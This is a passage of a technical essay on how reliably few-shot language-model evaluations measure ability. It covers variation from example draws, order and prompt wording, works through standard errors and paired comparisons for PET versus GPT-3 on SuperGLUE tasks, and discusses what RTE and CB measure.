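A balanced draw can still be unrepresentative. Suppose 30% of RTE hypotheses contain a number, and that this is unrelated to the right answer. In a draw with 16 examples of each label, there is an 8% chance that one label will have at least five more examples with numbers than the other. The model may then learn to treat numbers as evidence. Texts have many such features. With 20 that are equally common and unrelated to each other, about 81% of draws would have at least one misleading pattern of this size.

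Wrong labels are another problem. If 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong, 62% of draws of 32 examples will contain at least one. A single error among 16 entailment examples may do little harm, but if a CB draw has only two neutral examples and one is wrong, half the examples of that label are misleading.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) found that poorly labeled examples can lower a model's score. They gave GPT-5.2 examples of translations with the errors marked and had it mark the errors in new ones. Without examples, its F1 was 39.3. Examples from a public evaluation campaign lowered this to 37.0, and examples annotated by a single expert left it about the same, at 38.8. Only examples on which several experts had agreed gave a consistent improvement. The researchers also had to convert the public annotations from a different scheme, so annotator mistakes may not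 be the only reason those examples lowered F1.

Even a balanced and correctly labelled draw is consistent with many imperfect rules. A rule that is right on 80% of all items has a probability of 0.8³², or about 0.0008, of getting all 32 training examples right, so out of a million such rules, about 800 would fit the examples perfectly. For a rule that is right on 90% of items, the probability is 0.034. A model can't use the 32 examples alone to distinguish the rules that fit from a perfect one, and a different set of rules would fit another draw.

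Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) names it as one source of randomness in training, because models that start from slightly different weights can end up with different solutions. Pretraining makes a model more likely to learn some of the rules that fit the training examples than others, which is probably why scores don't vary even more.

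The effect of which examples are drawn is most obvious when there is only one. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) found that whether one example works better than none depends heavily on which example it is.

### Order, wording, seeds and hardware

Even with the same 32 examples, the score can depend on their order. In fine-tuning, each update to the weights affects what the next one does. With in-context learning, the examples form one text, and the model may rely more on some positions than on others. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2022) found that reordering the examples in a prompt could take a model from state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing.

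Zheng and colleagues compared order with several other factors for PET with DeBERTa. They held all settings at their best values and changed one factor at a time. These are the standard deviations of the test scores, in points:

| Factor varied | BoolQ | RTE | COPA | CB (accuracy / macro-F1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt pattern | 2.85 | 10.03 | 2.65 | 6.45 / 7.08 |
| Order of training examples | 0.87 | 1.87 | 2.17 | 3.01 / 4.73 |
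| Batch size | 2.44 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.89 / 1.32 |
| Learning rate | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 4.82 / 7.25 |
| How often training stops to check the development set | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.18 | 0.77 / 2.07 |

The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each update. The figures for the learning rate may be too low, because Zheng and colleagues tried only three similar values. The table leaves out the draw of training examples, so it can't show whether the draw matters more or less than the pattern.

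On RTE, the pattern affects the score more than five times as much as the order does. The pattern also had a large effect in the experiment with 64 labels and fixed settings, where scores ranged from 61.1% to 80.3%. The best pattern scored 11 points above the next best, and the other four all scored below 70%. Repeated runs with the same pattern had standard deviations between 0.9 and 4.4 points, far less than the gaps between the best pattern and the others.

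Researchers can publish a good pattern for anyone with the same task to use, so variation between patterns mostly reflects how someone chose the pattern. A draw, however, is supposed to represent whatever 32 examples the next person happens to label. Variation between draws is therefore inherent in learning from 32 examples.

Some of the sensitivity to wording comes from prompts that barely explain the task. PET's RTE patterns, for instance, contain no instructions. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that described the task and listed the possible answers, using models with 3 to 13 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the spread between wordings was 20 to 30 points for the minimal prompts and 2 to 3 points for the detailed ones.

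The instructions didn't always help, and on news classification they lowered accuracy for every model. Adding two examples per label was the most reliable remedy, especially with models trained to follow instructions. The tasks didn't include entailment, but the results suggest that wording would matter less for a current model with 32 examples than it did for PET.

Random starting weights mainly affect ordinary fine-tuning, which adds a new classification layer. PET has no such layer until distillation, and in-context learning involves no training at all. In Zheng and colleagues' retest with ALBERT, ordinary fine-tuning varied more than PET on six of the seven tasks. The standard deviation on RTE was 5.5 points for fine-tuning and 1.3 for PET, and for CB accuracy it was 18.3 and 4.5. But each run also divided the examples differently, so the starting weights account for only part of the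 difference. With DeBERTa, the two methods varied about equally on RTE.

The type of graphics card can affect results, as it did in a WSC experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They give no figures or explanation, but rounding is a likely cause. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Over hundreds of updates, these differences can grow until the model changes some of its answers. Publishing the seed and the 32 examples may therefore not be enough for others to reproduce a score exactly.

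### Measuring each cause separately

Zheng and colleagues' factor table has a weakness, which is that each factor varies while all the others stay at a single value. Order might matter a lot with one draw and very little with another. To deal with this, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, repeat the measurement under many different conditions. To study order, for example, they do the following:

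1. Fix everything else at random, including the draw, and run the model with several orders. Calculate the standard deviation of the scores.
2. Repeat this with many other random conditions and average the standard deviations. The result is the contributed deviation, which measures how much the score typically changes with order.
3. Take the mean score under each set of conditions and calculate the standard deviation of these means. This is the mitigated deviation, which measures how much everything except order matters.
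4. Calculate the overall deviation across runs in which everything varies.

These combine into an importance score:

importance = (contributed − mitigated) / overall

A score above zero means that the factor matters more than all the others together. In this invented case, accuracy depends only on the draw and the order:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
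| Draw A | 70 | 71 | 72 | 71 | 1.0 |
| Draw B | 59 | 67 | 63 | 63 | 4.0 |
| Draw C | 67 | 66 | 68 | 67 | 1.0 |

For order, the contributed deviation is 2.0, the average of 1.0, 4.0 and 1.0. The means of the three draws are 71, 63 and 67, so the mitigated deviation is 4.0. The overall deviation of the nine scores is 4.06, so the importance of order is (2.0 − 4.0) / 4.06, or −0.49.

We calculate the importance of the draw the same way, but down the columns. The columns have standard deviations of 5.69, 2.65 and 4.51, which average 4.28, and the column means have a standard deviation of 1.45. The importance of the draw is therefore (4.28 − 1.45) / 4.06, or 0.70.

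Someone who tested order only with draw B would get a standard deviation of 4.0, close to the overall 4.06, and conclude that order causes almost all the variation. With draw A, they would conclude that order hardly matters. Changing both the draw and the order in every run gives the overall deviation but doesn't show how much of it comes from each.

Pecher and colleagues found the same problem in real data. When they tested Flan-T5, a small Google model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the overall deviation was 2.2 points. The deviation due to the order of the examples was 3.0 points under a single set of conditions, but averaged only 0.9 over 20 sets. For Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, order seemed to matter more than the choice of examples under a single set of conditions (1.0 points against 0.4), but on average it mattered less (0.5 against 0.7).

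### What matters most

Pecher and colleagues applied the method to four models that learn in context, on seven classification tasks. For each factor, they ran each model 200 times, trying ten values of the factor under each of 20 sets of conditions. Every run used 1,000 test items.

The choice of examples was the most important factor for in-context learning, with an average importance of 0.25. Exceptions included Flan-T5 on tasks with more than two labels (−0.39) and Zephyr at judging whether two sentences mean the same (−0.43). The order of the examples had an average importance of −0.28 on two-label tasks and, excluding Zephyr, 0.16 on tasks with more labels. Pecher and colleagues conclude that in-context learning with randomly chosen examples is sensitive to order only for some models and tasks, whereas earlier researchers had thought the sensitivity was consistent.

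Order can affect accuracy even when its score is negative. In the invented table, order has a score of −0.49 but still moves accuracy by two points on average. Order often became more important when Pecher and colleagues used minimal prompts. Prompt wording had less effect on how much the choice of examples mattered.

They also fine-tuned two masked models, BERT and RoBERTa. The choice of which training items had labels was important on nearly all the tasks, with an average importance score of 0.34. The division into training and test data had a higher average, 0.52, but it also changes the test items, so part of its effect doesn't come from training. On two-label tasks, the order of the data (0.25) and the starting weights (0.19) mattered too. These models trained on as many as 1,000 labelled items, so the figures are weak evidence about fine-tuning on 32.

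The in-context learning experiments also differ from a 32-example test of RTE, because most prompts had only two examples per label, whereas a balanced RTE draw has 16. When Pecher and colleagues increased the number from two to ten per label, the choice of examples became less important for every model and task. For Zephyr on film reviews, its importance score fell from 0.39 to 0.02. This suggests that the draw matters less with 32 examples, although the score measures importance relative to the other factors and doesn't show how many points the spread fell by.

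None of the tasks tests entailment. The closest task is judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and Zephyr was one of the exceptions on it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the three larger models were compressed. Pecher and colleagues suspect that larger models are more sensitive, so their figures may be too low.

### Newer models and longer prompts

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They combined ten draws of examples with ten orders and calculated the average deviation for each factor, as Pecher and colleagues do for contributed deviation. The two factors mattered almost equally, with an average deviation of 2.25 points for the draw and 1.97 for the order.

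The case closest to a 32-example test is a task with 14 topics and two examples of each, 28 in total. Scores on this task had a deviation of 3.1 points across different draws of examples and 2.7 points across different orderings. This is strong evidence that the choice of examples affects in-context learning even when there are nearly 32 of them.

Li and colleagues' classification tasks all have at least four labels, and Pecher and colleagues also found that order is important on such tasks. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't necessarily contradict the finding that order matters less than the draw. Pecher and colleagues' results are the better guide for RTE, which has two labels. CB has three, so it falls between the tasks in the two experiments.

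Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally steadier, contrary to what Pecher and colleagues suspected. In the Qwen2.5 family, the deviation between draws fell from 2.5 points at 0.5 billion weights to 1.6 at 7 billion. But in the Llama 3 family it rose from 2.0 at 1 billion to 3.9 at 8 billion. For GPT-5-nano, the deviation was 2.0 points between draws and 2.3 between orderings. We therefore can't tell how sensitive a model is from its size or release date.

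Current models can also take far more than 32 examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 and tried five random orders of each set. Order made little difference on classification tasks, including SuperGLUE, but on mathematics and detective stories, where each example included a worked solution, scores varied more between orders as they added examples. Order may therefore still matter in a long prompt if the RTE examples include written reasoning.

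Researchers disagree about whether the choice of examples matters in a long prompt. Golchin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, note that with hundreds or thousands of examples, a random set does about as well as a selected one. However, *Refract ICL* (2025) reports that adding examples without careful selection can lower performance even in extremely long prompts. Its experiments include Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model with a very long input limit.

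The number of examples can also change how models rank. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B did much better than the other models on MNLI, the large entailment dataset, with 4 examples, but worse than all of them with 128. The same thing happened with other selection methods, so a bad draw can't be the reason. A comparison at 32 examples might have produced a different ranking again.

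Popov and colleagues found a milder effect with GPT-5.2. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples, with five random draws of each size. The average scores hardly changed, but the results were noticeably steadier with two or more examples.

### Averaging over draws or choosing the examples

The most direct remedy is to repeat the test with several draws and report the average and the spread. The average estimates how well a method does with a typical draw, and the spread shows how far one user's result might be from that average. GPT-3's procedure of drawing new examples for every test item gives only the average. Detecting a smaller difference between methods requires more draws.

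*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) follows this approach with models that process images and text. For each prompt size from 1 to 32 examples, the researchers prepared ten fixed sets, with balanced labels where possible, and used each set for all the test items. They reported the mean and standard deviation. Because of the balancing, the results describe only balanced draws. The standard deviation also includes some randomness in the models' answers, since the researchers sampled just one answer for each item and set.

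Other remedies replace the random draw with a selected set, as Ting-Yun Chang and Robin Jia did in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-Context Learning* (2023). According to Pecher and colleagues, Chang and Jia and others found that the order of the examples stopped mattering once they selected the examples more carefully.

However, stability doesn't guarantee a higher score. Schoch and Ji selected examples that worked well in many different orders. The resulting prompts were robust to changes in the order and number of examples but, to the researchers' surprise, did worse than prompts with randomly chosen examples.

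A score from a curated set of examples measures something different from a score from a random set. If someone searches 1,000 labelled examples for the best 32, the score depends on all 1,000 labels, so it belongs to the tuned setting.

Choosing an order also requires extra labelled examples. Li and colleagues tried up to 128 orders and kept the one with the best score on a development set. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach 98% of the accuracy of the best order. But this took about 250 labelled development examples, nearly eight times as many as a 32-example training set. The best order for one mathematics dataset was also no better than a random order on another.

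Selecting for coverage needs fewer extra labels. Popov and colleagues chose examples to cover as many types and severities of translation error as possible, without looking at the model's scores. Two such examples, covering about 85% of the categories, raised GPT-5.2's F1 from 39.3 to 44.8. Three examples gave 42.9 and four gave 44.2, so fuller coverage didn't help further. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) also reports good results from choosing varied examples with their labels in mind, for the task of linking software requirements to other documents. For CB, selecting for coverage would at least guarantee some neutral examples, but someone would first have to find them.

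Similarity-based selection goes further by choosing, for each test item, the labelled items that most resemble it. Chung and colleagues found that this worked for sorting messages to a bank into 77 categories, where similar messages often belong to the same category. On geometry, number theory and detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than the least similar ones or an unselected set. Two problems can look alike but need different solutions. The same difficulty may arise on RTE, since changing one word in a hypothesis can reverse the answer.

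Golchin and colleagues use the same large random set of examples for every test item and add a few examples similar to that item. This did better than random selection alone, and the computer can process the shared set once and reuse the result.

Similarity-based selection has a drawback in a test of learning from 32 examples, because it could use labels from a large part of the training set. Choosing 32 examples for each of RTE's 277 validation items means making 8,864 selections from 2,490 training items. The search needs no labels, but every selected item does. GPT-3's random draws also used far more than 32 labels in total, but each draw was a fair sample of what someone with 32 examples might have. Examples chosen to match the test item are not a fair sample, and the score then depends partly on how many labelled items there were to search.

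## How many test items and repeated draws a comparison needs

Few-shot methods often differ by only two or three points in published results. On RTE's 277 validation items, three points is about eight correct answers. A different set of 277 items, or a different draw of 32 training examples, could easily change the number of correct answers by that much, so we need to know how much scores vary by chance.

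### The standard error of an accuracy

The items in a test set stand in for all the similar items that someone might have put there instead. Suppose a trained model would get a share p of all such items right. Each test answer then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Adding up n independent answers multiplies the variance by n, and dividing the total by n to get the accuracy divides it by n². The accuracy therefore has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of this is its standard error:

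SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy p about 95% of the time, which gives the usual 95% confidence interval. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) checked the standard error formula on three classification tasks, including RTE with BERT, by retraining the models on resampled data. The scores varied about as much as the formula predicts.

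These are the results for PET's validation scores:

| Task | Items | PET's accuracy | Standard error | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CB | 56 | 85.1 | 4.8 | 75.8–94.4 | 73.5–92.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 95.0 | 2.2 | 90.7–99.3 | 88.8–97.8 |
| WSC | 104 | 80.1 | 3.9 | 72.4–87.8 | 71.4–86.6 |
| RTE | 277 | 69.8 | 2.8 | 64.4–75.2 | 64.2–74.9 |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Reducing CB's standard error to one point would take nearly 1,300 items.

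The last column uses a formula that works better for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with 3 to 100 items and known true accuracies. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The interval also collapses when a model makes no mistakes. For a model with 56 out of 56 on CB, it runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 93.6% to 100%. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

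(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Bowyer and colleagues recommend this or a Bayesian interval, which is calculated by starting with all accuracies equally likely and updating on the right and wrong answers. Both had about the right coverage at every size. Bootstrap intervals, calculated by resampling the test items many times, were too narrow.

Neither formula fits CB's macro-F1, which isn't an average over items. Bowyer and colleagues handle F1 scores by simulating plausible counts of each kind of right and wrong answer. Such a score can depend on very few items. CB's validation set has only five neutral items, and a model that finds three of them has a recall of 60% for that label, with a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%.

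In MultiRC, many answer options share a paragraph, so one error in processing that paragraph may make several answers wrong. The 4,848 options therefore carry less information than 4,848 unrelated items, and a standard error that treats them as independent is usually too small.

### PET and GPT-3 on RTE

On RTE's validation set, PET scored 69.8 and GPT-3 scored 72.9. The standard errors are

- PET: √(0.698 × 0.302 / 277) = 0.0276
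- GPT-3: √(0.729 × 0.271 / 277) = 0.0267

If we treat the two scores as independent, their variances add up:

SE of the difference = √(0.0276² + 0.0267²) = 0.0384

The 3.1-point gap is therefore about 0.8 standard errors (3.1 / 3.84). Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 42% of the time. The 95% interval for GPT-3's advantage runs from −4.4 to 10.6 points, so PET could be slightly better or GPT-3 could be much better.

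The two models may still differ. If we start by treating all accuracies as equally likely, there is a 79% chance that GPT-3's true accuracy is higher, but this is weak evidence for ranking two methods.

RTE's test set has 3,000 items, which lowers the standard error of the difference to 1.2 points. GPT-3 also leads on this set, by 69.0 to 67.2. The gap is smaller than on the validation set, but at 1.5 standard errors it is somewhat stronger evidence.

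With the same 32 training examples, PET scored 80.1 on the 104 WSC validation items and 88.4 on the 146 test items. The difference of 8.3 points has a standard error of 4.7, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. GPT-3's score also rose, from 75.0 to 80.1, so the test items may be a little easier. If two papers had reported PET's two scores for different methods, readers would probably have taken the higher one for a big improvement.

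PET's lead over GPT-3 on the SuperGLUE test sets came from CB and WSC, and the same calculation applies to both. On WSC, PET is ahead by 1.9 standard errors, but across eight tasks, two equally good models have a 34% chance of differing by at least 1.96 standard errors on one or more. On CB, PET's accuracy is 11.6 points higher, or 3.4 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test items. The gap may still be due to the choice of training examples. When Schick and Schütze trained PET on their second draw of examples, its accuracy on CB's validation set was 82.1%, the same as GPT-3's.

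### Adding the variation between draws

These standard errors treat the trained model as fixed. They cover other test items but leave out other training examples. If we average a method's scores over k draws and use the same n test items each time, the variance of the average has two parts:

Var(average) = s²/k + v/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores across draws. The item noise v depends on how much the items vary in difficulty for the method. It is at most p(1 − p), which it reaches if the model gets the same items right after every draw.

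PET's three RTE draws had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Suppose s is 3 points, the accuracy is 70%, and v has its maximum value. With one draw and 277 items, the two parts are 9 and 7.6 (in squared points), so the standard error is √16.6, or 4.1 points. The table gives the standard error for other combinations:

| Test items | 1 draw | 5 draws | 10 draws | 90 draws |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
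| 56 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 277 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3,000 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With a single draw of 32 training examples, the standard error never falls below 3 points, however many test items there are. Adding items only makes the estimate of the model's performance after training on that particular draw more precise. On CB's 56 validation items, however, more draws hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the items.

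This also changes the RTE comparison. GPT-3's standard error of 2.7 points already covers both sources of error, because each RTE item had its own draw. PET had a single draw, so adding the spread of 2.9 points raises its standard error from 2.8 to about 4.0 points. GPT-3's lead of 3.1 points is then about 0.65 standard errors of the difference.

Three draws are too few to measure the spread well. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one. With ten draws, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times.

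Item-by-item answers from one trained model can't replace repeated draws. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that such answers are very useful for measuring the randomness in how a model writes each answer, because each answer varies separately. The method doesn't work for the training seed or the draw of training examples, because each affects all the answers together.

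### Scoring every draw on the same items

Researchers usually divide the standard deviation of the scores by √k and report the result as the standard error. If all the draws share their test items, this calculation leaves out the v/n term. In the example, 90 draws on 277 items would give a standard error of 3/√90, or 0.3 points, while the standard error for new items from the same source is up to 2.8 points.

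In *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (2024), Lafargue, Smith and colleagues measured this problem in image classification, where researchers often build 600 episodes from one dataset by reusing images. On a set of 840 pictures of textures, one method's 95% interval was ±0.5 points with reuse and ±4.5 without it, partly because 840 images are only enough for about eight separate episodes. On a dataset of 7.7 million drawings, the interval was narrower without reuse because the dataset allowed far more than 600 separate episodes.

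The narrow interval is valid only for the average we would get from more draws on exactly the same data, which is rarely what people want to know about a method.

Bouthillier and colleagues describe the problem in terms of correlation. If single scores have variance V and any two of them have correlation ρ, then

Var(average) = V/k + ((k − 1)/k) ρV

As k grows, the first part approaches zero and the second approaches ρV. In the example, V is 16.6 and ρ is 0.46, so ρV is 7.6, the same as before.

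Anything the runs share can cause such a correlation. Bouthillier and colleagues chose a model's settings once and then repeated the training up to 100 times. On RTE, varying only the starting weights gave an average about as reliable as the average of two fully independent runs, and it was even less useful on their other tasks. Varying the data and other random factors as well worked much better. With the settings fixed, 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when they chose the settings again for each run.

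### Comparing methods in pairs

Two models tested on the same items tend to find the same ones hard. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the models tend to be right on the same items. Leaving it out, as in the calculation for PET and GPT-3, makes the standard error too large.

For right and wrong answers, only the items on which the models disagree matter. If b items are right only for the first model and c only for the second, then

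SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

GPT-3 got 202 of the 277 RTE items right and PET about 193, a gap of nine answers. The following splits would all produce that gap:

| Right only for GPT-3 | Right only for PET | SE of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 61 | 52 | 3.8 points | 0.8 |
| 27 | 18 | 2.4 points | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.4 points | 2.3 |

The first row is what we would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. In the last row, the same gap is fairly good evidence that one model is better, because equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 only 3.5% of the time. We would need both models' answers to each item to know which row is closest to the truth.

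Wang's comparison of more than 100,000 pairs of models gives a rough guide. On many tests, the paired standard error of the difference was about the same as the standard error of one model's accuracy. If this holds for RTE, the paired standard error would be 2.7 points, and GPT-3's lead would be about 1.1 standard errors. The tests were mainly of mathematics and programming, so the pattern may not hold for entailment.

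Pairing also works for draws. In this invented case, two methods train on the same five draws:

| Draw | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62 | 59 | 3 |
| 2 | 70 | 69 | 1 |
| 3 | 66 | 62 | 4 |
| 4 | 73 | 71 | 2 |
| 5 | 64 | 61 | 3 |
| **Average** | **67.0** | **64.4** | **2.6** |
| **Standard deviation** | **4.5** | **5.3** | **1.1** |

The paired differences have a standard error of 1.1/√5, or 0.5 points, so A's lead is about five standard errors. This is well above the threshold, which is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because there are only five draws. If we ignored the pairing, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.5²/5 + 5.3²/5), or 3.1 points, and the gap would look like noise. The paired comparison accounts for variation between draws but not between test items.

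Pairing helps more when the two methods' scores are more strongly correlated. Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' scores on images of traffic signs. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out, pairing at that correlation reduces the variance of their difference by about two thirds, as much as tripling the number of draws would. Over nine datasets, pairing raised the number of conclusive comparisons from 57 to 94 out of 135.

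Nobody could pair PET and GPT-3 by draw, because they had learned from different examples.

### FLEX's sample-size study

Someone with a fixed amount of computing time has to choose between many draws with few test items each and a few draws with many items. Bragg and colleagues studied this choice when they designed FLEX. Each FLEX episode has its own training draw and test items. Training their model on one episode took a little over a minute and a half, while each test item took roughly a tenth of a second, so adding an episode took about as much time as adding a thousand test items.

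They simulated the whole benchmark as follows:

1. Choose a budget between 24 and 84 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics card) and a number of episodes between 5 and 150. The remaining time determines how many test items each episode can have.
2. Choose the method's true accuracy, from 30% to 95%.
3. Give each episode its own accuracy, drawn from a normal distribution around the true one with a standard deviation of 5 points.
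4. Generate a right or wrong answer for every test item with that probability, and calculate the average over episodes and its 95% interval.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, and record how wide the intervals are and how often they contain the true accuracy.

At every budget, the intervals needed more than 60 episodes to contain the true accuracy 94% to 96% of the time. Fewer episodes also made the intervals wider. With five episodes, the 5-point spread between episodes alone gives a standard error of 5/√5, or 2.2 points, which adding test items cannot reduce.

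The smallest budget that worked well was 36 GPU-hours. Increasing it to 48 narrowed the intervals by 13%, and the next three increases narrowed them by 9%, 7% and 5%. Bragg and colleagues chose 48 GPU-hours, which is enough for 90 episodes per dataset with about 470 test items each.

Earlier tests of language models mostly used one to ten episodes, though one group used 1,000. Training the FLEX model 1,000 times would take about 27 hours per dataset.

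The figure of 60 depends partly on the type of interval. Bragg and colleagues used the bootstrap, which tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few values. An interval based on Student's t distribution accounts for uncertainty in the estimated spread, so it should have about the right coverage even with five episodes, but it would be very wide.

The simulation also generates answers independently for each episode, whereas the real episodes reuse items. One FLEX dataset, used for classifying questions by type, has only 500 items. Bragg and colleagues report 58.1% accuracy on it, with an interval of ±1.6 points over the 90 episodes. For new questions from the same source, item noise alone could add a standard error of up to 2.2 points.

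### Recent tests with few items

Many newer tests are even smaller than CB. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, including one with 30 problems and one with 40. One answer is worth 3.3 percentage points on the first and 2.5 on the second. The models choose their words partly at random, so their scores change between runs even without retraining.

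Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure may be a range, because accuracy over 30 independent answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. Either way, the variation was large enough to account for the gains several groups had reported from further training of one small model.

One recommendation for a 30-problem test is to average at least ten runs. This reduces the randomness in the answers, but every run uses the same problems, so the noise from the choice of problems remains. For this reason, Wang criticises test developers who base their error bars only on repeated runs. Averaging works best when combined with pairing, which compares the two models' results on each problem. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for a significant result with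 neither technique, 8 points with one of them, and 2 to 4 points with both.

On most SuperGLUE tasks, PET and GPT-3 pick the label with the highest probability, so running the same trained model again would give the same answers. Repeated evaluations of these models therefore have to use new draws.

*Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) is the closest recent study to RTE. Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues tested two models on entailment in 16 African languages. They took random subsets of 50 to 500 test items and measured how much accuracy varied between subsets of the same size. This variation fell quickly at first as the subsets grew, then levelled off at around 300 items, which they recommend as a minimum.

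The standard error keeps shrinking as items are added, but more and more slowly, with no special threshold at 300. At 50% accuracy, the formula gives 7.1 points for 50 items, 2.9 for 300 and 2.2 for 500. With 300 items, two independent scores near 50% must differ by about 8 points for the gap to reach 1.96 times the standard error of the difference. A test of 300 items is therefore enough to tell roughly how good a model is, but not to rank two similar methods.

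Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that small test sets make models look better than they are, because accuracy in some languages fell as they added items. But random subsets can't inflate accuracy on average, since they are as likely to be too hard as too easy. In Yoruba, accuracy fell for both models, which could happen if both were tested on the same few subsets and the small ones were easy by chance.

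### Reporting a comparison

Suppose one method really is three points better than another, with accuracies around 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting this, the standard error of the difference must be at most 3/2.8, or 1.07 points, where 2.8 is 1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. If the difference varies between draws with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the item noise follows Wang's rule, the comparison needs 10 draws and about 2,800 test items, or 20 draws and about 2,200.

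These figures are probably a little high, because averaging over draws also removes some of the item noise. But RTE's 277 validation items are still far too few. Even with unlimited draws, a comparison on them could reliably detect only differences of at least seven or eight points.

A researcher comparing two few-shot methods can do the following:

1. Decide in advance which difference would matter, and work out how many draws and items it takes to detect it.
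2. Fix the draws, train both methods on every one of them, and use the same test items throughout.
3. Publish the score for each draw and the answer to each item, so that others can make paired comparisons later.
4. Report the average difference and its 95% interval. For the variance, add the variance of the differences between draws, divided by k, to the variance of the average differences between items, divided by n. If the interval covers only one of the two sources, say which.
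5. With few draws, replace 1.96 with the value from Student's t distribution, which is 2.78 for five draws and 2.26 for ten. For a single accuracy on fewer than a few hundred items, use a Wilson or Bayesian interval.
6. Report how often the better method wins. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest calling an improvement meaningful only if it is statistically significant and the method wins in about 75% of paired runs.
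7. State how many tasks and methods you compared, including those that showed no difference.

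## What the entailment, coreference and word sense tests measure

A difference between two scores can be much too large to be due to chance and still be poor evidence about the ability a test is named after. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and tested each with 32 examples per task. The validation scores suggest that the tests measure quite different things. The table shows validation accuracy for five of the sizes, as reprinted by Schick and Schütze, and human accuracy on the test sets, as reported by Wang and colleagues.

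| Weights | RTE | CB | WSC | WiC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 125 million | 52.3 | 42.9 | 58.7 | 49.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 50.9 | 69.6 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 49.5 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 53.1 |
| 13 billion | 60.6 | 66.1 | 75.0 | 51.1 |
| 175 billion | 72.9 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 55.3 |
| People | 93.6 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 80.0 |

Scores on the four tests do not rise together as the model grows, which suggests that the tests don't all measure one general skill. RTE stays close to the 50% expected from guessing until the model has 13 billion weights, WSC stops improving at that size, and WiC hardly improves at all. CB and WSC have few validation items, so small changes in their scores mean little.

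### Entailment

RTE combines items from four competitions held between 2005 and 2009. The organisers counted a hypothesis as entailed if someone reading the premise would conclude that it is most likely true. This is looser than logical proof and leaves room for disagreement. If a ferry company cancels its Sunday crossings, most readers would accept that nobody could cross by ferry that day, but a careful reader might object that a second company could serve the route. Each item has only one recorded answer, and people agree with it about 94% of the time, so a model that scores 97% isn't necessarily better than people at judging entailment.

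CB tests a narrower skill, because its hypotheses are clauses that follow verbs such as "think" or "know" in the premise, usually inside a question, a negation or a conditional. The answer can depend on that one verb. "Did anyone believe that the boat had sunk?" doesn't indicate whether the boat sank, while "Did anyone know that the boat had sunk?" suggests that it did. A model that has learned what such verbs imply can do well on CB even if it can't make inferences that require everyday knowledge, such as how a wrecked pier would affect ferry service.

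Schick and Schütze's results with different pretrained models support this distinction. They ran PET on three models, using GPT-3's prompts for both tasks and no distillation:

| Model | RTE | CB accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| ALBERT | 74.7 | 87.5 |
| RoBERTa | 62.8 | 85.7 |
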